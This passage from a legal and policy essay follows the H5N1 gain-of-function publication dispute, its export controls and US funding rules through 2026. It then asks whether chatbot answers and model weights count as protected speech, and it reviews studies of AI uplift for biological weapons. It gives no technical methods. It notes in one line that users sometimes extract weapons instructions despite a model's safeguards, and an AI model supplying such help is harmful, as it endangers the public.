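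Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the board was right, because two of its three sources of new information were not public. One of the six dissenters complained to the NIH that the review was flawed and had led to flawed decisions, and the NIH replied. HHS accepted the new advice. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

The editors of Nature had commissioned their own assessment of the risks and benefits, which also favored full publication. They announced that they would no longer consider cutting key details from a paper or limiting who could read it. The editors of Science still supported an international system for sharing sensitive findings with people who needed them, so a future American request to withhold details might succeed with Science but not with Nature.

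### Whether a court would have stopped the papers

MTLR's *Biotechnology, Bioterrorism & the First Amendment*, a law-journal blog post from March 2012, suggested that courts might uphold cuts to the papers under Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case. In some ways the government would have had a better case than in 1979, because the results were new and a flu virus does not require the huge industrial base that a hydrogen bomb does. But the Pentagon Papers standard requires immediate harm, and it would have been hard for the government to win an injunction after the majority of its own advisory board decided in March that there was no immediate threat.

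An American injunction would also have had limited reach. It could have bound Science and Kawaoka, but Fouchier could have taken his paper to a European journal. The blog post called for international standards to address this problem, but noted that countries would then have to agree on who decides.

### Funding conditions and classification

The government can influence what scientists publish less directly by attaching conditions to its grants. But in 1991 a federal trial judge ruled for Stanford University after the NIH demanded the right to approve publications from a contract for artificial heart research. The MTLR post relied on that case for the principle that the government may choose which research to fund but needs a compelling interest to restrain the findings.

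One trial judge's ruling did not settle the law. In 2013 the Supreme Court said that the government may set conditions that define the program it funds, but may not use its money to control what recipients say outside that program. An agency could argue that the published paper is part of the research it funded. The scientist could answer that the agency paid for an experiment and is now trying to control a public debate.

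Publication conditions on grants also have practical drawbacks. Some universities refuse any grant that requires security review before publication. Dangerous results can also be unexpected, as with the mouse-virus paper Volokh discussed, which came from pest-control research. The Congressional Research Service put the federal share of American spending on basic research at only about 53 percent, so conditions on federal grants would not apply to much of it.

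Under National Security Decision Directive 189, the U.S. policy that President Ronald Reagan issued in 1985, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification when national security requires control. Agencies are supposed to decide whether to classify research before they award a grant, so scientists can turn down the money if they don't want to work in secret.

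The directive did little to help with H5N1, because the NIH had funded both projects as open research and noticed the danger only when the work was finished. Biology also has nothing like the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, so the government could not have claimed that Fouchier's findings were already secret when he wrote them down in Rotterdam.

### Export control

Export rules cover information as well as goods. In the United States, a scientist may need a license to send technical information about certain pathogens abroad, or to share it with a foreign colleague in an American laboratory. Violations can lead to fines and prison. Fundamental research is exempt if scientists ordinarily publish it and share it widely.

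Research can lose this exemption if the funder requires a security review before publication. A grant condition meant to catch a few dangerous papers could therefore bring a whole project under export control, including conversations between members of the same team.

In April 2012 *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, reported that the researchers' agreement to publish shortened papers had triggered American and Dutch export controls. Because they were no longer sharing their findings in full, they could not rely on the exemption for open research. Fouchier told a conference in London that export controls prevented him from giving the full details. The request to shorten the papers was voluntary, but agreeing to it exposed him to rules that carried criminal penalties.

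### The Dutch case

The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his paper to Science. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he published without one. The article adds that Dutch officials considered export control their only way to assess whether someone could misuse the information. This was the only time in the dispute that a government claimed the legal power to stop publication.

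In CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, Fouchier said he would never seek a permit for a scientific manuscript because "We do not want to create a precedent here". He predicted that the matter could end up in court if officials insisted on "censorship". But he later applied under protest and got the license on April 27, 2012. Erasmus then sued to establish that he had never needed one.

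European Union export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Erasmus relied on both exemptions, arguing that Fouchier wanted to understand how H5N1 spreads among mammals and that his methods were well known. In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that the court saw making the virus airborne as "a practical goal" that took the work beyond basic research.

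Fouchier had defended his study as basic science, but he had weakened that argument by also promoting its practical benefits for vaccines, drugs and the monitoring of wild viruses. Those benefits were the main reason for publishing a dangerous result, but they also supported the government's claim that the work was applied research, which the exemption does not cover. Other scientists who publish risky work because it is useful would face the same difficulty.

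In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling, holding that there had been nothing to decide because Fouchier had applied for a license and received it. This removed the precedent against Erasmus but did not settle whether publishing such research required an export license. The Dutch government told parliament, in an answer published in the Officiële bekendmakingen, that the decision left the export-control system in place and that officials would weigh each application rather than ban publication outright. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, found the scope of the basic-research exemption contentious in both Europe and the United States.

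In this case, as in *The Progressive*'s, a trial court sided with the government, and the dispute ended before a higher court decided whether the government could lawfully restrict the publication. But the Dutch court was applying European trade rules and did not have to use anything like the American presumption against prior restraint.

### Who called it censorship

Fouchier used the word about the Dutch license. In the United States, some scientists accused the board of trying to restrict academic communication, and others warned that publishing incomplete papers would delay research on pandemic defenses. Keim was annoyed. "We're being accused of being the bad guys," he said, although in his view the board had mostly pushed back against harsher rules. He defended the request, saying "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous". Kenneth Berns, another member, found the risk of misuse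 more frightening than in any earlier case the board had reviewed.

Other critics thought the board was too weak. Steinbruner said the government had set it up "not to do anything" and wanted compulsory oversight. Laura Kahn, a security expert at Princeton, thought officials should act when scientists apply for grants. This would avoid most of the free-speech problem, because there are no results to suppress if an experiment is never done.

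Civil-liberties groups seem to have played little part. The Congressional Research Service described the positions of officials, scientists, editors and the WHO at length but did not mention any civil-liberties groups. This is only weak evidence that they were silent, because the Service was writing mainly about science policy. But there was also no U.S. government order for them to challenge in court.

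Their record in earlier disputes gives some idea of where they might have stood. In the *Progressive* case, the ACLU did not rule out restraining technical information that met the Pentagon Papers standard, which the danger from the H5N1 papers probably would not have met. In the 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation backed Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who objected to needing an export license to publish encryption software. Fouchier's complaint was much like Bernstein's. Neither position implies that a journal should refuse a voluntary request.

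### From reviewing papers to refusing grants

Since 2012 American policy has concentrated on which experiments the government pays for. In late March that year, as the board was voting for the second time, the White House issued a policy on dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also cause serious harm. It required agencies to look for seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. If ordinary precautions were not enough, an agency could ask the scientists to cut details from a paper voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) noted that an agency could also classify the research or end its funding if less restrictive steps were not enough.

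The NIH checked 785 projects that used the listed agents and found ten that raised concern, seven of them on influenza. The short list of agents kept the policy from burdening most biologists, but the Congressional Research Service doubted that the policy would have caught the mouse-virus research, since that virus was not on the list.

Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that in February 2013 the government issued rules for funding H5N1 research and proposed new duties for universities. In *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, Malakoff and Enserink (2013) called the rules a direct response to the dispute and found that some advocates of tougher oversight were still unhappy. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and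 added another stage of review.

The Covid-19 pandemic revived the argument. Many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, and the United States had funded research on related bat viruses there. In May 2024 the White House announced rules covering more experiments, though the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described them as narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the new policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

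President Donald Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 rules in May 2025, before they had taken effect. The following month the NIH told universities how it would treat "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The University of Maine told its researchers that if the NIH considered such work dangerous, it would end funding in countries of concern or where oversight was inadequate, and suspend funding elsewhere. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported that the government had paused 40 projects, about half of them connected with tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a policy about runaway epidemics.

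In July, the administration released the permanent policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes. Two of these are making a biological agent spread more easily and changing which species it infects, so Fouchier and Kawaoka probably could not get federal money for their experiments today. A new review body will examine borderline proposals. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

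The ban applies only to federal money, and the administration acknowledged that stopping privately funded research would require a new law. Institutions that take federal money must still report any such work they do with other funds. The ban also leaves out purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern.

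Publication is a smaller part of the policy. Scientists may have to warn a journal before submitting a paper, and journals "could consider" reviewing such papers more strictly. Institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security", which the policy does not define. If an agency cut off a university's grants over a published paper, a court would have to address the question about funding conditions that Kraemer and Gostin left open. The policy also counts an "information hazard" among the harms that can make research ineligible, so a project could lose its funding because of what people might learn from it.

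Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Much depends on how agencies apply it. Their guidance was due in mid-November 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The 2025 suspensions continue until agencies issue the guidance and set up the new review process.

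### Misuse and benefits since 2012

No public evidence connects either H5N1 paper to an attack, an attempted attack or a laboratory escape. That is some comfort after 14 years, but it doesn't prove that publication was safe. Few people want to start a pandemic, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that anyone repeating the experiments would need considerable skill even with the methods. The proposed cuts could not have prevented an accident in the two laboratories that already had the viruses, but they might have reduced the number of other laboratories that tried to make them.

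The benefits are also hard to demonstrate. The papers answered a scientific question by showing that H5N1 could become transmissible through the air between mammals. Their supporters hoped that health officials could look for the same genetic changes in wild viruses and prepare before a pandemic began. Skeptics replied that too few people were collecting samples, and that officials who looked only for known changes might miss others. Kawaoka himself thought it more important to watch for dangerous traits than for particular genetic changes.

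Flu experts now use laboratory findings of this kind when they judge how dangerous a new strain is. But nobody has shown that either paper provided early warning of an outbreak or led to a vaccine that would not otherwise exist. Knowing the warning signs is also of little use if nobody is testing the animals, and H5N1 probably spread among American dairy cattle for months before anyone identified it there in March 2024.

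## Whether AI models and their answers count as speech

Everyone in the H5N1 dispute assumed that a scientific paper is speech. A chatbot's answer to a question about the same virus is harder to classify, because no person wrote it. If the First Amendment does not apply to such answers, the government can restrict them without meeting the tests courts apply to restrictions on articles and manuals.

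A law might control a model's answers, for example by requiring a company to make its chatbot refuse questions about nerve gas, or it might stop a developer from publishing the model's weights. Courts could treat these laws differently, because people read the answers, whereas only a computer can run the weights.

### The *Garcia* ruling

American courts have decided very little about chatbot answers. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots playing a queen from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades.

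In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Courthouse News reported that she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind most chatbots. The company had compared its product to media that the First Amendment protects, and Conway wanted to know how they were alike.

She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU, a university institute in Tennessee, so she could still do so later. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". The two rulings are in tension, because that right would give the company little protection if the output turned out not to be speech.

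A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, so three civil-liberties groups urged Conway to allow it. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called her analysis "cursory" and warned that early rulings on a new technology can become "defaults" for decades. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) took no position on who should win, but argued that chatbot answers can be protected speech. By March 2026 the parties had settled, and no appeals court had answered the question.

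### The listener's right

One argument for protection begins with the person who reads the answer. It has four steps:

1. The First Amendment protects people who receive information as well as people who speak.
2. A reader keeps this right even if the source of the information has no First Amendment rights.
3. A chatbot's answer is information, although no person composed it.
4. A law that stops the chatbot from answering therefore restricts its readers.

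The Supreme Court has accepted the first step many times. In 1943 it ruled for Thelma Martin, whom police had arrested for taking Jehovah's Witness leaflets door to door, and said that freedom of speech includes the householder's right to receive them.

*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) supports the second step. A federal law required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review* without sending in a card. The Court struck down the requirement because it burdened his rights, without needing to decide whether the Chinese government had any right to send him the magazine.

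Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI + 1A* that readers have a right to more than whatever the government lets companies offer. He cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book because the city's law did not require him to know what was in it. The Court reasoned that a bookseller who was liable for the contents of every book in his shop would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold thinks the same would happen if AI companies were liable for everything their chatbots produce.

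The case law does not cover the third step. People wrote the *Peking Review*, and the Court has sometimes described the right to receive information as the counterpart of someone's right to send it. Barthold admits this, but he points to other opinions that treat access to information as valuable in itself. I think he has the better argument. Someone who asks a chatbot how vaccines work can learn the same things he would from an encyclopedia, and a government that wanted to keep him ignorant would have the same reason to block both.

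The listener's right protects a dangerous answer from regulation no more than it protects a dangerous book. If a reader has no right to buy a particular manual, asking a chatbot for its contents does not create one.

### The developer's choices

Another argument, based on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), treats the AI company as an editor. That case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court explained that choosing and arranging the contents of a collection is expressive even when other people wrote them. A majority of the justices joined this passage, though the Court did not strictly need it because it sent the cases back to lower courts for a different reason.

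AI developers also make choices when they select the text on which they train a model, hire people to rate its draft answers, and write rules for its behavior. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation compared developers to Joseph Weizenbaum, who programmed an early chatbot, ELIZA, to ask about other family members when a user mentioned her mother. He could not predict every conversation, but his rules determined how the program would reply. The two groups called developers' rules for their models editorial judgments, and cited OpenAI's published rules, which tell its models not to give detailed steps for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

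Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, wrote separately that AI might be different. If a company leaves a large language model to determine which posts are hateful and remove them, she asked, "has a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice?" She distinguished this from an algorithm that carries out a choice people have already made.

Barrett raised the question without answering it, but in *Garcia* Conway relied on Barrett's opinion. Barthold lists two other courts that used it in 2025, a federal appeals court in California and a state court in North Carolina, both in cases about social media. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies in a case over a California law on social media feeds. Techdirt's hostile commentary *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First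 Amendment* (2026) complained that the court had protected a company's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. None of these social media rulings concerned chatbots, but a court that does not regard an automated recommendation as the company's speech may be just as doubtful that an automated answer is.

Barthold argues that an output can count as speech even if no human chose it specifically. He thinks some human choice at an early stage is enough, because judges could never settle how much more to require. Jackson Pollock, he notes, did not know where every drop of paint would land, and his paintings are still his expression. Barthold also cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade who had admitted almost every group that wanted to march. The parade supports his argument less than he suggests, since every group in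 it consisted of people with something to say. Pollock is a better comparison, but he applied the paint himself, whereas a model's developers usually play no part in individual answers.

The editorial argument would give a company a strong defense against a law that forced its chatbot to answer weapons questions, but it does little to protect the answers. OpenAI's rule is a choice to refuse such questions. If a user gets weapons instructions out of the model anyway, OpenAI has failed to prevent an answer it did not want, and it is strange to call that answer OpenAI's expression. A developer that deliberately removed all safeguards would have a better claim that the answers reflected its choices, but in a lawsuit the same decision could be evidence that it meant to help.

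The two groups also argued that some answers are the user's own speech, such as a poem or a polite complaint to a neighbor that the user asked a chatbot to write. That makes sense when the user supplies the idea and the chatbot only words it. It makes less sense when someone asks how to make a poison, because he is asking for information he doesn't have.

### The argument that nobody is speaking

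Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that the First Amendment protects speech only when it comes from someone with First Amendment rights, and that no such person speaks when a chatbot answers. Salib teaches law at the University of Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. He considers each possible speaker in turn:

- The model has no rights, because the Constitution protects the speech of humans under American jurisdiction.
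- The developer built the model to produce almost any statement, including many on subjects the developer knows nothing about and many it would reject. Parents do not speak whenever their child does.
- The user asked the question in order to get something new, so the answer is no more the user's speech than another person's reply would be.
- The company has speech rights only to protect those of the people behind it, and none of them is speaking.

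Salib would still give AI answers some protection. Courts partly protect listening and tools for speech, such as loudspeakers, and he would treat AI answers the same way. Laws that burden these often face intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law substantially furthers an important interest. That test is much easier to pass than strict scrutiny, and Salib says it would leave lawmakers "significant, but not limitless, discretion". He fears that a safety law narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny would prevent fewer catastrophes.

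Atkinson, who teaches at the University of Texas business school, and the AI researchers Hwang and Morrison go further in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025). They argue that a model produces likely sequences of words without intending to communicate anything, so its output is not speech and its users have "either weak or no" First Amendment right to receive it. They add that no binding American decision has protected something made without significant, intentional human involvement. They cite, among other cases, a 1983 ruling in which an appeals court declined to consider the free-speech rights of Blackie, a talking cat. They would make an exception if a developer directed its model to produce a particular message, but they don't think merely filtering the output is enough.

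In *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, Navaroli (2026) attributes to Stanford law graduates a related theory that words are speech only if the speaker knows what he is saying. No developer knows what a chatbot is saying as it answers. Navaroli also reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google responsible for false statements in its AI search summaries, which the court described as the result of an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction. Germany has no First Amendment, so the ruling shows only that another legal system could apply that distinction.

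Salib is persuasive about who counts as a speaker, but his claim that developers cannot control the answers needs some qualification. A law requiring refusals makes sense only if developers can train their models to refuse. That control makes a refusal look like the company's own choice, but it does not make every sentence the model produces the company's message.

Atkinson and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that because a chatbot's output has no speaker, listeners have no right to receive it. Salib does not take that step, which has consequences that are hard to accept. A state could forbid chatbots to explain evolution, and the First Amendment would give students little or no protection, even though they would lose the same knowledge as if the state had banned a textbook. The premise about intent may also become harder to defend if models get better at making and carrying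 out long-term plans, as Salib expected, because judges would struggle to decide whether such a system intends anything. Judges could avoid the problem by holding that only human intentions count, but that would not justify taking away the listener's right.

### Code as explanation and code as a tool

Publishing a model raises a different problem, which courts first faced with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which can explain an idea to other programmers. A computer then translates it into object code, which people can hardly read but which makes the machine do something. Around 2000, three appeals courts considered whether publishing code is a form of speech, given these two uses. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, reviewed their decisions and found less agreement than lawyers usually claim.

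*Bernstein* (1999) concerned a mathematician who needed an export license to publish his encryption software. The majority ruled that encryption source code is expressive because cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues test them, and that the license requirement was therefore a prior restraint. It expressed no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool". The ruling has no binding force because the court withdrew it in order to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing could take place.

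In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code whether or not a particular programmer is using it to explain something. The court would consider the code's practical function only when applying intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed that test.

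*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The defendant had posted both its source code and its object code. The court held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never speech, but that code can be speech when it conveys information to another programmer. The defendant still lost, because the court upheld the law against distributing such programs. It reasoned that the law targeted the code's ability to unlock a disc, not the information it conveyed.

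Even under the decisions most favorable to programmers, calling code speech meant only that the government had to justify its rule, and in *Corley* the government succeeded.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing them for the state's residents. That November New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's license. The company and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, argued that this violated the First Amendment. The case then moved between courts in Texas and New Jersey for years because they disagreed about which should hear it.

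On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against them. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment can apply to code, but not to purely functional code. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score produces only music, which is itself expressive. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she wrote that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. She also cited Judge Sneed's opinion in the mushroom-guide case, which compared an aeronautical chart to a compass.

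Under Krause's approach, a court must consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. The company had listed its file types and asserted that they have artistic and political value, but it had not explained what each kind of file did or expressed. It had also declined the trial judge's invitation to add these facts. Krause therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether gun files can ever be speech.

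Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggested that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, because the court accepted that some code qualifies. Defense Distributed saw the ruling as a defeat for programmers generally. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court in August to hear the case, the company's lawyers argued that a court should first treat code as speech, as in *Junger*, and only then consider what it does. They noted that threats and incitement also have practical effects, yet courts call them speech before deciding whether the government may punish them. They added that the gun files do nothing by themselves, since a user also needs a printer, other software, materials and some judgment.

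The order determines who has to prove what. Under *Junger*, the government must justify its law as soon as someone wants to publish source code. Under Krause's test, the publisher must first show that the code expresses something, or it gets no First Amendment review. Two weeks after her decision, a federal trial court in Florida followed it in another case and refused temporary relief because the challengers had not supplied enough facts.

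New Jersey had told the Supreme Court that it would not respond to the petition. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, reported that the Court then ordered a response by October 26. A single justice can ask for a response, so the order shows some interest but does not mean the Court will take the case.

### Testing open weights

No court seems to have decided whether publishing a model's weights is speech. Salib calls weights "code" because they supply the rules that determine a model's output, while Atkinson and colleagues say that models are not code. The label matters less than whether weights convey information to anyone.

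Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, so in this respect weights are more like object code. Training produces them automatically, and Salib describes them as far too complex for humans to interpret. An expert who looked through the billions of numbers would learn almost nothing about what the model can do, whereas a trained musician can follow a written score.

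But researchers do study weights, using other software. They trace how a model reaches its answers, look for hidden flaws and check the developer's claims. Some of this work requires a copy of the model. The majority in *Bernstein* relied on a similar practice among cryptographers, who published source code so that others could test it. In *Corley*, even object code could be speech between programmers. A laboratory that releases weights with a paper so that other scientists can reproduce its results has a reasonable claim to be communicating with them.

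However, usefulness to researchers cannot by itself make something speech. A virologist can learn a great deal from a sample of a virus, but mailing the vial is still not speech. Weights are closer to speech than a vial is, because they consist entirely of information and people share them by publishing them. But the developer explains its work mostly in the paper, the documentation and the source code used for training. A law could restrict only the weights and leave these alone, much as New Jersey's law did not apply to the company's text files about federal gun laws.

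Krause's test might therefore protect some releases and not others. A small model that scientists use mainly for experiments would be more likely to qualify for protection than a commercial model that most people download to run as a chatbot. An AI developer could avoid Defense Distributed's mistake by describing in detail who studies its weights and what they learn.

Under *Junger* and *Corley*, a court that treated weights as speech would probably apply only intermediate scrutiny to a rule about what the weights enable a computer to do. But what a program does is harder to separate from what it expresses when the program is a language model. The DVD program unlocked discs and the gun files help to make guns, whereas a chatbot's main function is to produce text for people to read. If Congress restricted open weights because users could get weapons instructions from them, a developer could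 argue that the law was aimed at the content of those instructions and should face strict scrutiny. The success of that argument would depend largely on whether the model's answers were speech.

This argument would be less persuasive for a model that produced designs for a machine to make rather than explanations for a person to read, since those designs would be much like the gun files. It also would not help much against a rule based on something other than a model's answers, such as the model's ability to break into computers by itself.

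### Weapons assistance and everything else

A ruling that chatbot answers are speech would not create a right to weapons assistance. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation told Conway that such a ruling would not rule out liability over chatbots or settle how strictly courts should review restrictions on them. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), the law professor Mary Anne Franks noted that speech can still be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. A company that knowingly helped a user plan a poisoning could still face prosecution under the bomb-making statute or a lawsuit like the one over *Hit Man*. Courts would apply the same test to a ban on general answers to unknown users as to a ban on a printed manual.

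A ruling that a chatbot's answers are not speech, and that readers have no right to them, would affect answers on far more subjects than weapons. The two groups imagined laws that would make chatbots "teach the controversy" about evolution, refuse to write wedding vows for same-sex couples, or suppress evidence that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bloomberg Government that a state could also require chatbots to recognize only two genders.

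Barthold pointed to President Donald Trump's July 2025 order requiring AI models used by the federal government to be neutral and free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He thought this might be lawful because the government was choosing tools for its own use. Without First Amendment protection, officials could try to impose the same rule on every chatbot in the country.

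Atkinson and colleagues want the government to be freer to regulate AI, partly so it can limit misinformation. The civil-liberties groups fear that power most, because officials would decide what counts as misinformation. Salib's position is safer in this respect because it preserves some protection for listeners, and it still makes weapons laws easier to defend.

The First Amendment might block some of these laws even if a chatbot's answers were not speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a state law restricting the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. The Court did so even while assuming that the data was a "mere commodity". A court could use the same reasoning against a law meant to keep one side of a debate out of chatbot answers. The comparison is imperfect, however, because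 the messages in *Sorrell* came from human marketers.

Judges may also be able to uphold a weapons rule without deciding whether chatbot answers are speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing the sale of the video app TikTok, and upheld the law. A court could assume that a chatbot's answers are speech and ask whether a narrow ban on weapons assistance is justified. Upholding the ban this way would not give officials new power over answers on other subjects, such as evolution or marriage.

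## How much AI adds to information already public

Much of the case against restricting dangerous information depends on the factual claim that people who want it can already get it. The Progressive's witnesses pointed to encyclopedias, Jerry Berman to chemistry textbooks and farming manuals, and the Justice Department to at least 50 publications in the Library of Congress. If a would-be poisoner can find the answer in a library book, making a chatbot withhold it protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. The first experiments with chatbots, in early 2024, supported this argument. Later results are more mixed, and the models have improved a great deal since those first experiments.

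### Why courts would care about marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond that of books, the internet and other existing tools. Unlike uplift, it also depends on how many people would try to make a weapon. If almost nobody wanted to make one, a chatbot could add little risk even if it would greatly help anyone who did.

Marginal risk matters to both parts of strict scrutiny. A ban on chatbot answers may not serve its purpose if the same information stays in libraries, a doubt the Justice Department raised about banning a single bomb manual. A narrower rule might also be just as effective. If chatbots add nothing to what a textbook says about a toxin but do help people whose experiments keep failing, a rule against that practical help might be enough, and students could still ask how the toxin works.

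The government generally has to prove that the speech it wants to restrict causes harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies did not show that the games caused harm. "Ambiguous proof will not suffice," the Court wrote. It was more willing to trust officials' predictions in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which concerned foreign terrorist groups. The evidence about AI and weapons is ambiguous enough that a case could depend on which approach the court follows.

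Marginal risk matters much less when the speaker knows what the listener is planning, as in the Justice Department's example of the bank's floor plan.

The result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. A company about to publish a model's weights can compare it with models people can already download, and find that it adds almost nothing. But every company could say this in turn, and their models together might have added a lot. For a law that covers the whole industry, the fairer comparison is with what people could learn from books and search engines alone.

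### Finding, assembling and coaching

An AI system might help someone find a fact, put scattered facts together, or get past the practical difficulties of the work.

Books and search engines are good at supplying facts to readers who know what to look for. A manual also assembles the facts, but only if somebody has already written it. A chatbot can assemble them on request, for one reader's purpose and level of education. Howard Morland needed six months to do this himself, and the government argued that the result was a secret even if the facts were public.

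Books are least useful for coaching. They can list common mistakes, and a video can demonstrate a technique, but a learner can't show either one a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. For this kind of help, a chatbot is more like the private lessons Christopher Arthur sold than like a library. Asking another person for lessons is risky for someone who wants secrecy, and a chatbot may reduce that risk, depending on how closely the company that runs it monitors its users.

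### The studies of early 2024

RAND, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, so chance could easily explain the difference RAND saw.

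OpenAI's study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, tested 50 experts with doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

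These results fit the library argument, but they could not prove that chatbots added nothing. Fifteen teams are too few to detect anything but a large effect, and RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023. Both studies also graded written work, so neither tested whether a chatbot could coach someone at a laboratory bench.

### Better answers on paper

By 2025, models had become much better at answering biology questions. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of the kind of practical questions that come up when an experiment goes wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on the test, even on questions from their own specialties. But experts wrote the questions, and a beginner might not know what to ask.

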